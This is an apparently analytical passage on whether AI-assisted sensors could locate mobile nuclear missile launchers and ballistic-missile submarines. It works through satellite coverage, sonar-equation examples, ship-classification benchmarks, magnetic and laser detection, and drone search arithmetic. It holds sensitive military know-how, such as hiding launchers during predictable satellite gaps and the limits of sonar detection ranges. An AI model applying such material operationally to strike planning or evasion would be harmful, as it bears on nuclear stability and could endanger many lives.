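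These percentages measure how much of the road network is covered, not the odds of finding a launcher. A crew that knew where the gaps were would use the uncovered 3 per cent. Lieber and Press reply that hiding in the gaps confines the missiles to a smaller area, where the attacker can concentrate other sensors. They concede that launchers could dash from shelter to shelter between satellite passes, that air defences may shoot down the drones, and that concealment remains possible. But they think hunters will usually win because they are richer and because many countermeasures create new weaknesses. Lieber was less pessimistic about the other side's chances when he told Inside Science that "the North Koreans will have their own countermeasures".

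### Li and MacDonald on the gaps

Li's study of Chinese missiles, a harder target, reassures neither side. If the United States knew where every launcher was when it attacked, mobility alone would not protect them. With the launchers moving at 40 km/h, destroying each one would take 8 to 16 warheads, depending on how dense the roads are. China had about twenty such missiles in Li's scenario, so 320 warheads would be enough, and the United States had several times that number.

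Some of those numbers have changed in China's favour. Li's calculation used 1.7 million kilometres of road, but China now counts more than 5 million, partly because official statistics include village roads. That moves most of the estimate to the upper figure of 16 warheads per launcher. China also has far more launchers. At that rate, attacking 200 of them, a number chosen only for illustration, would take 3,200 warheads.

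Li also thought the United States could not know where the launchers were in the first place. A constellation of 21 moving-target radar satellites would lose track of launchers when they passed behind buildings or trees, reached junctions or stopped. China could also put a launcher inside a flat-sided box that reflects radar waves away from the satellite. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a smaller echo shortens the radar's range. Li calculated that cutting the launcher's reflection to a fifth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and cutting it to a fiftieth would raise it to 200.

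Launches have become much cheaper since 2007, when 200 radar satellites looked far too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The radar still needs a large antenna and a lot of power, though, so cheaper launches solve only part of the problem.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald used one set of models to design radar constellations, simulate how often they would detect launchers, estimate how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and calculate how many warheads it would take to cover that uncertainty. MacDonald found that tracking would require 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures such as decoys and jamming could still defeat it. The cost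 estimate may well be too high now that launch costs have fallen so much, but the countermeasures have not become more expensive.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a 2023 talk, MacDonald added that earlier studies implicitly assume the launchers' owner runs them badly. This assumption matters because, as a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) explains, anyone who can predict a satellite's orbit can predict the gaps in its coverage. The owner can therefore move launchers during the gaps and hide them the rest of the time. An attacker would lose track of these launchers for as long as they could keep hiding.

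Uncertainty about a launcher's position also grows with each gap. A launcher that drives through ten separate 24-minute gaps and hides in between could end up 160 kilometres from its last known position. A circle of that radius covers about 80,000 square kilometres, or two thirds of the area of North Korea. The crew would need a good hiding place at every stop, which is much harder to find in a small country under constant surveillance than in a large one with forests and tunnels.

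### Why they disagree

Much of the difference comes from country size. Lieber and Press assume that a satellite can take up to twelve radar images per pass, each covering 150 by 150 kilometres, for a total of 270,000 square kilometres. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, so one pass could scan it twice. China covers about 9.6 million, and scanning it once would take about 36 satellites working at the same moment. An attacker could skip the deserts and concentrate on the areas around known garrisons, but would then miss any launcher that had left those areas.

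Drones are even harder to scale up to large countries. If four stealthy drones can cover most of North Korea, covering China at the same density would take roughly 320 in the air at all times, and Russia would take more. They would also have to survive some of the best air defences in the world. Drones that stay outside the border can watch a good part of a narrow peninsula but very little of the Chinese or Russian interior.

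The two sides also measure different things. Lieber and Press mostly ask how much of the road network sensors can observe during a conflict, while MacDonald asks whether an attacker can follow every launcher for days or weeks before a strike, through bad weather and long winter nights. MacDonald's standard is closer to what an attacker would need to destroy a whole force, but an attacker that expected to be hit anyway might accept less.

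On large countries, MacDonald and Li have the better argument. In *The End of MAD*, Glaser (2025) introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and similarly concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". The arguments are more evenly matched on North Korea. Lieber and Press show that driving a launcher there in wartime would be very dangerous, which is an important finding, but they do not show that the United States could find launchers that stayed in their tunnels.

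### What AI can and cannot change

Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, is more optimistic about the hunters' chances. Bracken describes Cold War reconnaissance as "low touch", with occasional satellite passes and few agents. Now many different sensors, including drones, hacked computers, security cameras and mobile phones, can "touch" the same launcher repeatedly. AI would aim these sensors and find the launcher in their data. In Bracken's account, the breakthrough would come from combining technologies rather than from any one sensor, much as Uber built its service by joining phone networks, maps and payment systems that other companies had developed.

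This is a good description of how a serious hunt would be organised. It also offers an answer to MacDonald, since a hacked phone can be tracked under cloud and between satellite passes. But the hunt's success depends on the other side making mistakes. If a crew leaves its phones behind and drives at night under cloud, most of these sensors can't find it, and the attacker has to wait for the next radar satellite.

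AI could still help a good deal with what happens during a gap. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to have taken any of four roads. A satellite checks three of them, would have detected the launcher nine times out of ten on any of these, and finds nothing. The chance that it is on the fourth road rises from 25 per cent to

0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 77 per cent

A computer can repeat this calculation for thousands of roads after every pass and point the next sensor at the most likely ones. The method depends on the 90 per cent figure being accurate. If trees lined one of the three roads, a sensor could miss a launcher there, and the computer would send the next sensors elsewhere.

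To follow a launcher, software must also recognise it again after each gap in coverage. Suppose it picks the right vehicle 98 times out of 100. With a gap every 24 minutes, there are 60 gaps in a day, and the chance of still following the right vehicle after all of them is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent. Better software would raise this chance, and so would shorter gaps, because fewer other trucks could mix with the launcher during each one.

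*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) drew the same distinction before most of today's models existed. It said machine learning could in principle help states find and track launchers, but warned that a disarming strike needs the information in real time. Models have improved enormously since then, but the warning still holds because it was about the supply of fresh observations as well as the quality of the software.

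### Hunts in Iraq and Iran

The 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds, which ended without a confirmed kill, shows that even a mobile launcher's recent position may be of little use in destroying it. Coalition aircrews saw 42 launches from the air, but they located the launcher well enough to drop weapons only eight times. The Iraqi crews left quickly, and their launchers were hard to tell apart from other trucks in the desert at night.

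Iraq did fire fewer missiles after the first days of the war, perhaps because its crews had to spend more time hiding. That is a partial success for a conventional campaign, but it would be a poor result for a country trying to prevent nuclear retaliation, because hidden launchers can still fire later.

Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. After twelve days of war, the Israeli military said it had destroyed around 200 launchers, about half of Iran's stock. That total is its own count. It released videos of many strikes, but a video of an explosion may not show whether the vehicle was a loaded launcher, an empty one or a decoy. Iran's salvos shrank considerably during the war, which suggests the attacks had an effect, but Iran kept firing, and its missiles killed people in Israel on the last morning before the ceasefire.

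Israel had unusually good conditions for finding launchers. It had spent years collecting intelligence on Iran's missile force, and it quickly gained enough control of the air to keep aircraft and drones over the launch areas. Its planes also bombed the entrances of underground bases, which could trap launchers without anyone having to find them on the road. This is close to the campaign that Lieber and Press described, with drones filling the gaps that satellites leave. Yet even by Israel's own count, half the launchers survived. Iran had no nuclear weapons and its crews had to come out and fire repeatedly, whereas a nuclear-armed state might need to fire each launcher only once.

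Israeli officers reportedly said that AI had helped them sort intelligence before the first strikes, but this does not show that it found launchers on the move. According to The Decoder, the American military used AI to pick thousands of targets in the 2026 war, but that total does not separate launchers on the road from buildings.

### Ukraine's strike on the bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers at several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. The difficulty was getting weapons to the bases. The bombers were easy to find because they were parked in the open at publicly known airfields, where commercial satellites regularly photographed them.

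Ukraine's security service solved this by smuggling small drones into Russia, hidden in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries. After about a year and a half of planning, the lorries parked near the bases, the cabin roofs were opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off, by Ukraine's count. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed, a figure that includes types other than the seven Tu-95s mentioned earlier.

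AI played a supporting role. Pilots steered the drones by video over mobile phone networks. Ukrainian officials said that AI could help a drone that lost its signal continue along a planned route, and that engineers had trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum to find the aircraft's weak points. Such software would help a drone in the last seconds of its flight, when the bomber was already in view of the camera.

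Drones hidden near a missile garrison could threaten launchers in much the same way, but only while the launchers were there. Once the launchers had driven off, someone would have to find them before the drones could attack.

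## From how far away can a missile submarine be detected?

Published figures suggest that sonar might detect a quiet nuclear submarine on slow patrol from a few hundred metres to a few tens of kilometres away, depending on the sea and the size of the sonar. The cameras and radars that search for launchers are of little use against submarines, because most light and radio waves fade out within 100 metres of water. Sound can travel hundreds or even thousands of kilometres underwater, so navies mainly listen. AI helps them get more information from the sound their microphones pick up, and a simple equation gives a rough estimate of how much further they can hear with AI.

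### How the sea bends sound

Sound moves through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, and variations of only a few per cent are enough to bend it. This creates the deep channel that the SOSUS microphones relied on, and also three patterns that matter to a submarine nearer the surface:

- A *surface duct* is a well-mixed layer at the top of the sea. Sound bends upwards in it, bounces off the surface and stays in the layer, so a sonar in the duct can hear a submarine in the duct from far away.
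- A *shadow zone* is a region that little sound reaches, often just below a duct. A submarine there is hard to hear from a ship.
- A *convergence zone* is a ring where sound that has dived into deep water comes back up and concentrates. A sonar might hear a submarine 60 kilometres away and lose it at 40.

These patterns can change within a day. On a summer afternoon the sun warms the surface water, which makes sound from a ship's sonar bend downwards and miss shallow submarines further out. A submarine's crew can measure the water temperature and choose a depth where the submarine is hard to hear.

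### The sonar equation

Passive sonar means listening for the sounds a vessel makes without sending out a pulse. Engineers predict its performance in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels means ten times the power and every 3 decibels about twice. Multiplying powers becomes adding decibels, so the whole calculation is one line:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − (ambient noise − array gain) − detection threshold

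- *Source level* is how loud the submarine is at a distance of one metre.
- *Transmission loss* is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
- *Ambient noise* is the background of waves, rain, ships and animals.
- *Array gain* is the benefit of using many microphones. Noise comes from all directions and the submarine's sound from one, so adding the microphones' signals in step favours the submarine. A hundred microphones can gain up to about 20 decibels.
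- *Detection threshold* is how far the sound has to stand out before the sonar reports a contact. As with the image models, a lower threshold means more false alarms.

The sonar detects the submarine when the signal excess is zero or more. Take an illustrative submarine with a source level of 110 decibels, in a sea with 65 decibels of noise, and a sonar with an array gain of 20 and a threshold of 5. The sound can then lose

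110 − (65 − 20) − 5 = 60 decibels

before the sonar misses it. If the sound spreads out evenly in all directions, which engineers call spherical spreading, the loss at a distance of r metres is 20 × log₁₀(r). This reaches 60 decibels at 1,000 metres, so the sonar can hear the submarine from 1 kilometre away.

If better processing lowers the threshold by 5 decibels, the sound can lose 65 decibels and still be detected. It loses that much over 10^(65/20) metres, or about 1.8 kilometres, so the area that the sonar covers more than triples.

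The gain can be larger in a duct, where sound spreads sideways but not up or down and so weakens more slowly. Suppose the sound spreads equally in all directions for the first 100 metres and then stays in the duct. The loss is then 20 + 10 × log₁₀(r), so the original sonar detects the submarine at 10 kilometres and the improved one at about 32 kilometres. Real ducts leak, especially at the low pitches that submarines make, so these figures are upper limits.

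The submarine's own noise matters more than any of this. *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 study in the *Texas National Security Review*, collects source levels for nuclear-powered submarines from open sources and warns that they may be inaccurate. The table applies the same illustrative equation to these levels, assuming spherical spreading.

| Submarines (published source level) | Loss allowed | Detection range | Range with 5 dB better processing |
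|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2010s (95 dB) | 45 dB | 0.18 km | 0.32 km |
| Russian, 2010s (110 dB) | 60 dB | 1 km | 1.8 km |
| Chinese, noisiest estimate (120 dB) | 70 dB | 3.2 km | 5.6 km |
| Soviet, 1970s, quietest estimate (150 dB) | 100 dB | 100 km | 178 km |

The same improvement that adds 78 kilometres of detection range against an old Soviet submarine adds only about 140 metres against a modern American one, so the Cold War record is a poor guide to how well AI would work today. Two missile submarines, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, even collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

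More detailed calculations give longer ranges, mostly because they assume bigger arrays. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese study that estimated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in a strait in the western Pacific. A ship-towed array would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a long seabed array would detect it at 5 to 63 kilometres. The seabed array could detect a faster submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres, but a missile submarine on patrol has little reason to speed up.

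The spread in these estimates comes from varying conditions in the sea. On an underwater slope in the South China Sea, a small change of direction can change the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. In the example above, an extra 20 decibels would cut the range from 1 kilometre to 100 metres. Background noise in the deep part of the same sea can differ between summer and winter by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels. An AI system that gains 5 decibels could therefore easily do worse in poor conditions than an older sonar does in good ones.

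Without AI, 5 decibels is hard to gain. Doubling the number of microphones adds at most 3 decibels. Listening ten times as long adds about 5 if the submarine's sound stays steady, but the submarine moves and the water changes in the meantime.

Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, does not depend on the submarine's noise, so it often has a longer range than passive sonar against modern submarines. But the sound weakens both on the way out and on the way back, so 5 decibels of better processing extend the range by only about a third. The submarine can also detect the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives it time to leave.

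### What machine learning changes

A sonar computer turns sound into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. A submarine's pumps and generators run at steady speeds, so each appears as a thin straight line. The propeller makes the hiss of flowing water rise and fall, and from this rhythm an analyst can work out how fast the shaft turns and how many blades the propeller has. A neural network can learn such patterns from labelled spectrograms, much as networks learn to recognise launchers in photographs.

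AI would be most useful for separating faint tones from clutter. A simple detector checks whether one tone is louder than those at neighbouring pitches. A neural network can look for several faint tones that appear and drift in pitch together, and it can learn to ignore the tones that fishing boats make. With fewer false alarms, the navy can set a lower detection threshold, which is where a gain like the 5 decibels in the example would come from.

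The size of the gain depends on the background noise. If the noise were purely random and the tone steady, good conventional detectors would already be close to the mathematical limit, and a network could add very little. It can add more in busy waters, where much of the noise has a pattern. Stefanick argues that signal processing cannot in general make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. A sonar that searches a large area checks for a signal thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million checks an hour, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 gives its operators 100 false alarms an hour.

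Machine learning can also help locate the source. An established method calculates the pattern of sound that a submarine at each possible position would produce across the microphones, then picks the position that fits best. The method fails if its model of the water is wrong. A neural network can speed up the calculation or learn the patterns directly from recordings. Intagliata's *Computers Learn to Use Sound to Find Ships* describes an early experiment off California that took the second approach. Researchers trained algorithms on the sound of cargo ships at 28 microphones, together with the ships' GPS positions. The algorithms then located ships to within a couple of hundred metres at distances of up to 10 kilometres. Bob Headrick of the US Office of Naval Research called the data relatively simple. Cargo ships are also often at least 60 decibels louder than the submarine in the example,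 which is at least a million times the power. Training on missile submarines in the same way would require their GPS positions, which an opponent will not supply.

The easiest gain to achieve may come from software that monitors many sensors for one operator. An operator who can handle eight microphones instead of four can cover up to twice the area, although each microphone's detection range stays the same.

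### Tests on public ship recordings

Researchers outside the navies have tested the other task, classifying the sounds a sonar picks up, on recordings of ordinary ships. Many report that their models identify the type of ship correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on 300,000 hours of human speech and retrained it on ship noise. It scored over 99 per cent on the two most popular collections of recordings, DeepShip and ShipsEar.

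Scores like this can be misleading. Researchers usually cut each recording into clips a few seconds long and often split the clips randomly between training and testing. Clips of the same ship on the same day may then end up in both sets, so the model can score well by memorizing that ship instead of learning what tankers in general sound like.

Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (*UniqueShip*, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. They trained the same kind of network twice on each collection, once with clips or recordings split at random between the training and test sets, and once with each ship confined to one set. The collections have four or five classes, so guessing would score 20 to 25 per cent.

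| Collection | Accuracy, ships shared between training and test | Accuracy, unseen ships only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip | 83% | 67% |

Other groups have found similar drops. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published model that had reportedly scored 95 per cent on DeepShip. Their version scored 99 per cent on its training data but 62 per cent on recordings it was not trained on. They could not attribute the gap to a single cause because the original paper omitted some details of its method.

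More data improves accuracy, but slowly. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) assembled 4,521 hours of recordings, nearly 100 times as much as DeepShip. Their best model scored 69 per cent on unseen DeepShip vessels, compared with 68 per cent without the additional recordings, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about 1.

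Identifying ships in new waters is another problem. Huang and colleagues trained models on recordings from Canada and tested them on 30 recordings of passenger ships from Spain. Older networks identified 53 to 70 per cent of the full recordings correctly, and the speech model identified 97 per cent, or 29 of the 30. The speech model's result is promising, but the test was small and included only passenger ships, so a model that answered "passenger ship" every time would have scored 100 per cent.

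General-purpose models do not yet offer an easy way to interpret underwater sound. *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models, all of which accept sound and text, on 13 kinds of simulated underwater noise. They scored between 2 and 13 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. Replacing the recordings with silence lowered their accuracy by at most about 5 points, so they were hardly using the sound. None of the models had been adapted to the task, so the result does not show how well a navy's own model would do.

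Submarines would be harder in some ways. The labels in the Canadian collections come from ships' transponder signals, which a submerged submarine does not send. Most of the labelled ships were within about 2 kilometres of the microphone, so these tests start after the sonar has detected something loud. Navies have secret recordings of submarines to train on, but not of many different ones, because there are few to record. China, for example, has six missile submarines.

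On the other hand, a navy may need to recognise only those six. Cao and colleagues tried something similar with 50 known ships. From a ten-second clip, their model picked the right ship 53 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing, and included it in its top five answers almost 70 per cent of the time. A navy that could keep listening for an hour would probably do better, but it would still have to get close enough to hear the submarine.

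### The trial at RIMPAC

In July 2026 the US Navy tested an AI sonar system called SensorMAX off Hawaii, during the multinational naval exercise RIMPAC. According to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating microphones that radio back what they pick up. The software monitored the sound and helped the crews identify targets. Each crew could watch up to eight buoys at once, twice as many as before.

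The system can also learn during a mission. When the crews met a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent a small update to the helicopters over an encrypted link. This could help the model handle new waters and new vessels, since it no longer has to rely on recordings from somewhere else. But a wrong label can also reach every aircraft within minutes. If an operator labels a fishing boat as a submarine, the crews could spend the rest of the day responding to false alarms from fishing boats.

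Richard Whitfield, a Lockheed Martin engineer, gave the only public performance figure. According to Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, he said the software shortened the initial detection phase by seven and a half minutes in an earlier test against a standard training target. The company had expected about five. Whitfield also said the system did "better than expected" in initial identification at RIMPAC and is ready for real operations.

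Seven and a half minutes is useful in a local hunt. A submarine moving at 5 knots covers about 1.2 kilometres in that time, so the crew would have around 4 square kilometres less to search. But Lockheed Martin has not said how long detection took before, how far away or how quiet the submarine was, how many false alarms the software raised or how often it missed. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can check its claim that the exercise "proves" its system beats traditional methods.

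Helicopter crews also need some idea of where to drop the buoys, so the trial provides little evidence about searching large areas. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that Chinese media have claimed a similar AI system that combines sonobuoys with data on water temperature and salinity.

### A warmer sea may carry sound less far

People debating AI and submarines usually assume that the sea will stay the same. *Climate Change and Military Power* tested this assumption with computer simulations of six deep-water areas, three in the North Atlantic and three in the western Pacific. It used average temperatures and salinities for 1970–1999 and projections for 2070–2099 to calculate the speed of sound at each depth and how far away a sonar could detect a submarine. It kept everything else in the sonar equation fixed.

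In four of the six areas, detection mostly became harder. The table shows some results for passive sonar that can tolerate a loss of 80 decibels, 20 more than in the example above.

| Area and submarine depth | Range, 1970–1999 | Range, 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the Bay of Biscay, 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Beyond the Bay of Biscay, 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Greenland Sea, 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
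| Philippine Sea, one case | 10 km | 7 km |
| Sea of Japan, 100 m, sonar at a similar depth | 10 km | about 45 km |

Detection ranges hardly changed in the South China Sea and near Tenerife. The losses elsewhere generally occur because the sea warms from the top, which bends sound further down and away from sonars near the surface. The two increases in the table matter more for noisy submarines that have to stay shallow, like North Korea's, than for missile submarines that can dive deep, whose crews would choose another depth.

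These changes are large. Under spherical spreading, cutting a range from 60 to 20 kilometres would take nearly 10 decibels of extra loss, about twice the gain from better processing in the example. But the study used the worst-case scenario for greenhouse gas emissions, which many climate researchers now consider unlikely, and it looked half a century ahead. Sonars, submarines and shipping noise will all have changed by then. The study gives good reason to doubt that detection must keep getting easier, but it has little bearing on the next ten years.

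### Magnetic fields

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, even when the boat is silent and still. Aircraft have carried magnetometers to look for this distortion since the Second World War. Their range is short because the hull acts like a bar magnet, or dipole, whose field weakens with the cube of the distance, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong.

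Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, a magnetometer that can measure a field a thousand times weaker detects the submarine from at most ten times as far away. Stefanick puts the present range at about 1 kilometre and mentions claims of 6 kilometres for new quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through its effect on atoms or superconducting circuits. Going from 1 to 6 kilometres would take a sensor 216 times as sensitive. *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* (Lisman 2019) describes a laser-based magnetometer that promised to be 20 to 30 times as sensitive as those on American patrol aircraft, which would have extended the range only about threefold.

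The same rule applies when a submarine reduces its magnetic signature. Lisman cites onboard equipment that cancels 99 per cent of the hull's signature. If it works that well, it cuts the detection range to between a quarter and a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

Natural magnetic noise further reduces the detection range. For illustration, take a submarine whose field is 0.01 nanotesla at 1 kilometre, compared with about 50,000 nanotesla for the Earth's field. At 10 kilometres the submarine's field has dropped to 0.00001 nanotesla, while ocean swell alone can produce around 1 nanotesla near the surface, because salt water conducts electricity and moves through the Earth's field. Currents in the upper atmosphere, iron-rich rocks and shipwrecks add more noise, and even a perfect sensor would pick up all of it along with the submarine's field.

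In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had tested a quantum magnetometer off Shandong, hanging it from a drone on a cable about 20 metres long to keep it away from the magnetic fields of the motors. The sensor is designed to work at any angle to the Earth's field. Some older types have blind spots, especially near the equator, so this would be an advantage in the South China Sea. The researchers mapped the magnetic field over a patch of sea only a few hundred metres across. Repeated measurements agreed to within about 1 nanotesla, but the researchers did not report finding a submarine.

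The illustrative submarine's magnetic field falls below 1 nanotesla beyond about 215 metres. In practice, the drone might detect the submarine from farther away, because flying past it produces a brief bump in the readings, which is easier to notice than a steady error of the same size. But nothing in the published trial supports a detection range of many kilometres. Drones are promising mainly because they can fly low and are cheap enough for a navy to use many of them.

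AI filtering could help magnetic detection more than most other non-acoustic methods. Two sensors a short distance apart measure almost the same disturbance from the upper atmosphere, so a computer can subtract it. A neural network can learn how the readings change when the drone tilts or speeds up, and can compare the rest with maps of the local rocks. This brings the practical range closer to what the sensor could achieve in a quiet laboratory. The submarine's signal still weakens with the cube of distance, however, and filtering works less well against noise that looks like a submarine, such as the signal from an unmapped wreck.

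### Wakes on the surface

A moving submarine pushes up a small hump of water above itself. Lisman gives the example of an American missile submarine travelling at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) at a depth of 100 metres, which raises the surface by 1.6 centimetres. The height grows roughly with the square of the speed, so at a quarter of that speed the hump is about 1 millimetre high, on a sea with waves of a metre or more. The hump also shrinks as the submarine goes deeper.

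The wake behind the submarine may be easier to detect than the hump. The sea is layered, with warm, light water on top of cold, dense water. A submarine stirs the layers and sets off *internal waves*, which travel along the boundaries between them. If the disturbance reaches the surface, it can make some strips of the surface slightly rougher and others smoother. Synthetic aperture radar measures roughness, so a satellite carrying it could in principle detect the pattern.

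The American satellite Seasat showed in 1978 that radar in space could map wave patterns and even features of the seabed, and both superpowers studied wake detection intensively. Wake detection has a real physical basis, but a Chinese simulation study that Stefanick quotes found that the chance of detection "decreases dramatically" when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. Stefanick found no public evidence that satellites can reliably detect missile submarines at patrol speed and depth.

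Image recognition might help if a submarine's wake leaves a faint but regular pattern on the surface. A navy could create its own training data by sending submarines along known routes under its satellites. It would then have to rule out natural internal waves and the wakes of surface ships, which are common and can look similar. The method would fail if wind had erased the pattern.

### Laser light, heat and chemical traces

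Blue-green laser light goes deeper into water than other colours. An aircraft or satellite can send down a pulse and look for an early reflection from the submarine's hull, or for a dark gap where the hull blocks light that would otherwise scatter back. Lisman puts the greatest detection depth at about 200 metres in 2019, and reports that some expected 500 metres because of a Chinese satellite project called Guanlan.

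Water weakens light exponentially with distance, a steeper decline than the cube rule. Suppose the light loses about 5 per cent of its strength per metre, a plausible figure for fairly clear ocean. After a trip down to 100 metres and back, about one part in 22,000 is left, and scattering in other directions reduces that further. A laser a thousand times as powerful would reach only about 70 metres deeper.

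Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at about 7,000 metres per second would have to fire its laser about 2,000 times a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide with three pulses. At 1 joule per pulse, the laser would need an average power of 2 kilowatts, a fifth of what the smallest laser weapons use. Clouds would also interrupt the laser, and over the Taiwan Strait they cover between half and four fifths of the sky on average. Drones carrying lasers could fly below the clouds, but each would cover a much smaller area. Algorithms can pick a weak reflection out of the background, as long as enough light returns to form one.

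A nuclear submarine also releases heat. As an illustrative calculation, a submarine on slow patrol whose reactor gave off 30 megawatts into water flowing past at 2.5 metres per second would warm that water by about 0.02 °C, if the heat spread evenly over a wake as wide as the hull. The wake then widens and cools. The warm water rises only until it reaches water of equal density, so it may never reach the surface, and infrared cameras measure the temperature of only the top fraction of a millimetre of the sea.

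Navies have also looked for flakes of paint and traces of radioactivity, but Lisman reports that new technology has not improved these methods much. A sensor has to pass through the submarine's wake to find such traces, or to measure small underwater changes in temperature and salinity. That makes these methods more useful for following a submarine than for finding one.

Some plankton glow when a passing hull disturbs them. In 1918 this glow revealed the German submarine U-34 in the Strait of Gibraltar, where Allied forces sank it. The method works only on a dark night, with the right plankton and a submarine close to the surface, and shoals of fish cause the same glow.

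## Could drones and seabed sensors find or follow submarines across an ocean?

Drones and seabed sensors could make it much harder for submarines to pass through narrow waters undetected. Finding a quiet submarine in the open ocean is far more difficult, because a sonar with a range of 2 kilometres covers only about 13 square kilometres, and the submarine may be anywhere in an area of millions. Drones need no crew, so they let a navy put many more sonars to sea, but whether it could deploy enough depends on how many the search would require.

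### The arithmetic of a search

The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out a basic formula for the US Navy during the Second World War. If searchers move at random through an area, their chance of detecting a given submarine at least once is

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt / A)

Here W is the width of the strip that the searchers sweep (twice the detection range), v is their speed, t is the time they spend searching and A is the area to be searched. Wvt is the total area they sweep. The exponential accounts for overlap, because random paths cross water that another searcher has already checked.

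Take 100 drones that move at 10 km/h and can detect the submarine from 2 kilometres away, so each one sweeps a strip 4 kilometres wide. In a day they sweep 100 × 4 × 10 × 24 = 96,000 square kilometres. If the submarine is somewhere in a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, their chance of detecting it is

1 − exp(−96,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 9 per cent

Using AI to plan better routes for the drones would hardly help at this scale. Even if their search areas never overlapped, the chance of detecting a given submarine in one day would rise only from 9.2 to 9.6 per cent. More drones would help, but raising the chance to 90 per cent would take about 2,400 of them. Even then, if ten submarines were hiding in the area, the chance of detecting all ten that day would be only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A submarine found in the morning could also be 100 kilometres away by evening.

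Covering the area would take about 80,000 fixed sensors with the same 2-kilometre range, or 96,000 with enough overlap to leave no gaps. Even if each of the 80,000 raised only one false alarm a week, operators would get more than 11,000 a day.

The result depends heavily on the detection range and the area, as these illustrative cases show.

| Case | Chance for 100 drones in a day | Fixed sensors needed |
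|---|---|---|
| Range 2 km, 1,000,000 km² | 9% | 80,000 |
| Range 0.18 km, same area | under 1% | 10 million |
| Range 20 km, same area | 62% | 800 |
| Range 2 km, 100,000 km² | 62% | 8,000 |
| Range 2 km, passage 100 km wide | enough drones for four full lines | 25 in a single line |

The 0.18-kilometre range comes from applying the sonar equation to a modern American submarine. Improving the processing by five decibels would cut the number of fixed sensors needed from about 10 million to about 3 million, which is still far too many to be practical.

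Knowing when a submarine left port also shrinks the area to search, but the advantage fades quickly. Suppose it leaves a straight coast at 10 km/h in an unknown direction. After 24 hours it could be anywhere in a half-circle of about 90,000 square kilometres. If the 100 drones start searching then, they have a 41 per cent chance of detecting it in the first day of searching. Their chance never rises above 65 per cent, because the area grows faster than they can sweep it. Starting six hours after it left would give them a 97 per cent chance in the first day of searching. Drones that had to travel 1,000 kilometres first would arrive more than four days after it left, and their chance would never exceed about 22 per cent.

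### Four ways to hunt

A navy can search the open ocean, watch a narrow passage, follow each submarine from its port, or enter a bastion.

| Strategy | What autonomy makes cheaper | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ocean search | Keeping many sonars at sea for weeks | Area, energy, getting reports home |
| Barrier at a narrow passage | Watching all the time without warships | Submarines that never need to cross, sabotage |
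| Trailing from port | Keeping a hunter outside every base | Speed, energy, losing contact |
| Entering a bastion | Risking a vehicle instead of a crew | Defenders, distance, communication |

Open-ocean search is the least promising. Stefanick notes that American missile submarines can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of sea. In 20 million square kilometres, the 100 drones would have about a 0.5 per cent chance per day of detecting a given submarine, and raising that to 90 per cent would take about 48,000 drones.

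Drones can't make up for this by going faster. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed uses energy about eight times as fast and covers only a quarter of the distance before it runs out. One of the longer-lasting designs, Cellula Robotics' fuel-cell drone Guardian, has a range of 5,000 kilometres and can stay under water for 45 days, according to *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026). If it spread its full range over those 45 days, it would average less than 5 km/h, about walking pace.

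A drone that detects something also has to report it. Radio hardly works under water, and sound carries little data and might alert the submarine. Strachan imagines a large drone that stays on patrol and releases a tiny one, which swims to the surface and radios a short report. Two companies demonstrated such a release in 2022. Even so, if 90 minutes pass before an aircraft arrives, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square kilometres.

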